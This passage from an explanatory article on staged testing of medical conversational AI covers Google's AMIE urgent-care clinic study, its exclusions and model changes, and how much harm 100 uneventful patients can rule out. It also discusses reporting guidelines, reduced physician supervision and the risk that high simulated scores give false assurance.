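The reference diagnoses were weaker than those in a good simulated test. No diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, often because the complaint went away by itself. The diagnoses were also not fully independent of AMIE, since many of the doctors who wrote the charts had read its suggestions. Doctors who had read the material said in 57% of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

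Brodeur and colleagues also put AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans into a similar format and asked physicians to compare them. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat, so the comparison shows how each performed in its normal setting, not which reasons better from the same facts.

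#### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the 114 patients who started a conversation with AMIE, 100 finished. Five dropped out because the system failed, and seven because of technical trouble on their side or departures from the protocol. The other two said during their conversations with AMIE that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. Their bookings had given a different reason, so screening by the stated complaint will let some unsuitable patients through.

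The study also excluded people whom clinic staff had sent to emergency care, people whose main language was not English, and people without a laptop or desktop computer. Half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. About two thirds of the participants were women, 49% were White and 26% were Black. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the study provides no evidence of whether AMIE would send a real patient to emergency care in time.

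After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced the system's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. The disease-management study with actors had used Gemini 1.5. Results from one stage should therefore be applied to the next with caution, and a system that changes enough should return to an earlier stage. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a video version of Google's AMIE with 15 actors and 100 scenarios, although the text version had already been used with patients.

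### How much harm 100 patients can rule out

Suppose each patient has the same probability *p* of serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* patients is seriously harmed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that no one in a study of 100 patients will be seriously harmed.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a harmless study becomes so unlikely that it would happen only 5% of the time. For 100 patients:

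(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

If no serious harm occurs in 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. This upper limit, *p*, can be approximated for any number of patients, *n*. Taking logarithms of the general equation, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

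| Patients, none seriously harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If AMIE seriously harmed 3% of patients, that would mean about 43 people among the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits. One hundred uneventful conversations cannot exclude a rate that high, though nobody has reason to think AMIE is that dangerous. The ten-patient pilot could exclude only a rate above about one in four, but it was still worth doing because it could expose a major fault in the supervision before 90 more people took part.

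The bound also applies only to the rate of harm when a physician is watching. The study included no patients who needed emergency care, so it sets no limit on the rate of harm for them. Each of the two Gemini models talked to about 50 patients, so the bound for either model alone is nearly 6%.

### What early studies should report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. It covers safety problems, errors and how people used the system, as well as accuracy. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a DECIDE-AI stage 1 evaluation of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in an emergency department. It reports that staff integrated the system safely but used it less and less over four weeks. A simulated test would have missed this decline because the simulated user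 keeps using the model throughout.

Brodeur and colleagues followed a different guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies of language models. They also registered their study in advance, so readers can check whether the reported outcomes match the planned ones. Reporting guidelines make a study easier to judge, but they don't set an acceptable rate of harm, so the researchers and the ethics board still have to choose one.

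In the United States, legal duties can begin before any patient or doctor sees the output. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the ethics board for a silent trial must decide whether the software counts as a medical device under federal rules. If it does, further oversight applies. The guide also requires checks for bias across patient groups and recommends documenting how the system handles deliberately difficult inputs before it moves to the next stage. For a history-taking model, these inputs would be simulated patients who hide a crisis or insist on a wrong diagnosis.

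### From close supervision to a controlled trial

Live supervision protects patients well but uses at least as much physician time as an ordinary interview, so a system that always needs it cannot relieve a shortage of doctors. Brodeur and colleagues mention a looser arrangement at the health company Alan, where a physician must rate each reply from its chatbot within 15 minutes. Another version of AMIE, which has so far been tested only with actors, takes the history and gives its conclusions to a physician instead of the patient. Each reduction in supervision lets some errors go unnoticed for longer, so researchers should treat it as a new study and start again with a few patients.

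A supervised study without a control group cannot show that patients benefit, even if it is large. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the clinic study supports no quantitative claim about efficacy because it lacked a controlled comparison, and that larger controlled studies will follow. Patients who chatted with AMIE may have arrived better prepared, but so might patients who had spent the same time writing down their symptoms.

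A controlled trial would assign patients at random to the model or to usual care and count outcomes such as missed diagnoses, needless tests and emergency visits. If doctors miss 10% of important diagnoses and the model could cut this to 8%, the researchers would need about 3,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* found 23 relevant trials in a US registry in March 2025, and none had reported results.

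### Delay and false assurance

Critics of a long staged path point out that patients are waiting. Schmidgall and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment. The abstract of the emergency-department study in *Science*, reprinted by MedicalBrief, refers to an "urgent need for prospective trials". Staged testing also doesn't stop people from using the technology on their own. Graham, Auger and colleagues note in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* that tools that can converse with patients are already widely available. In the AMIE clinic study, 24% of participants had already used a chatbot for their own health.

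Simulation is rarely the main source of delay. Johri and colleagues finished their simulated conversations within days, while the clinic needed eight months to recruit 100 patients and had to raise its payment from $25 to $50. Skipping the simulation would save little time and would expose real patients to faults that software could have revealed. Delay is a stronger objection when a developer keeps refining a simulated score instead of moving on to tests with people.

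The opposite objection is that a high score will make everyone less careful, and several results support it. In the psychiatric study, an automatic test tripled the apparent gain, and simulated users have only weakly predicted how real people fare. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that Gemini chose AMIE's plans over the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to Gemini's bias toward model-written text. Actors can mislead as well. Patients in the clinic study trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies, although physicians still rated its conversations highly.

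False assurance is the more serious problem, because it could lead a clinic to remove the supervisor who would have caught the error. More simulation won't solve this, but using the results more strictly would help. A dangerous failure with a simulated patient is a good reason to hold a model back until somebody has fixed the cause. A high score should only allow the model to start the next stage, with as many safeguards as any other model that passes. This rule adds little delay, and a promising system would reach its first ten supervised patients sooner than if it spent another year on simulated ones.
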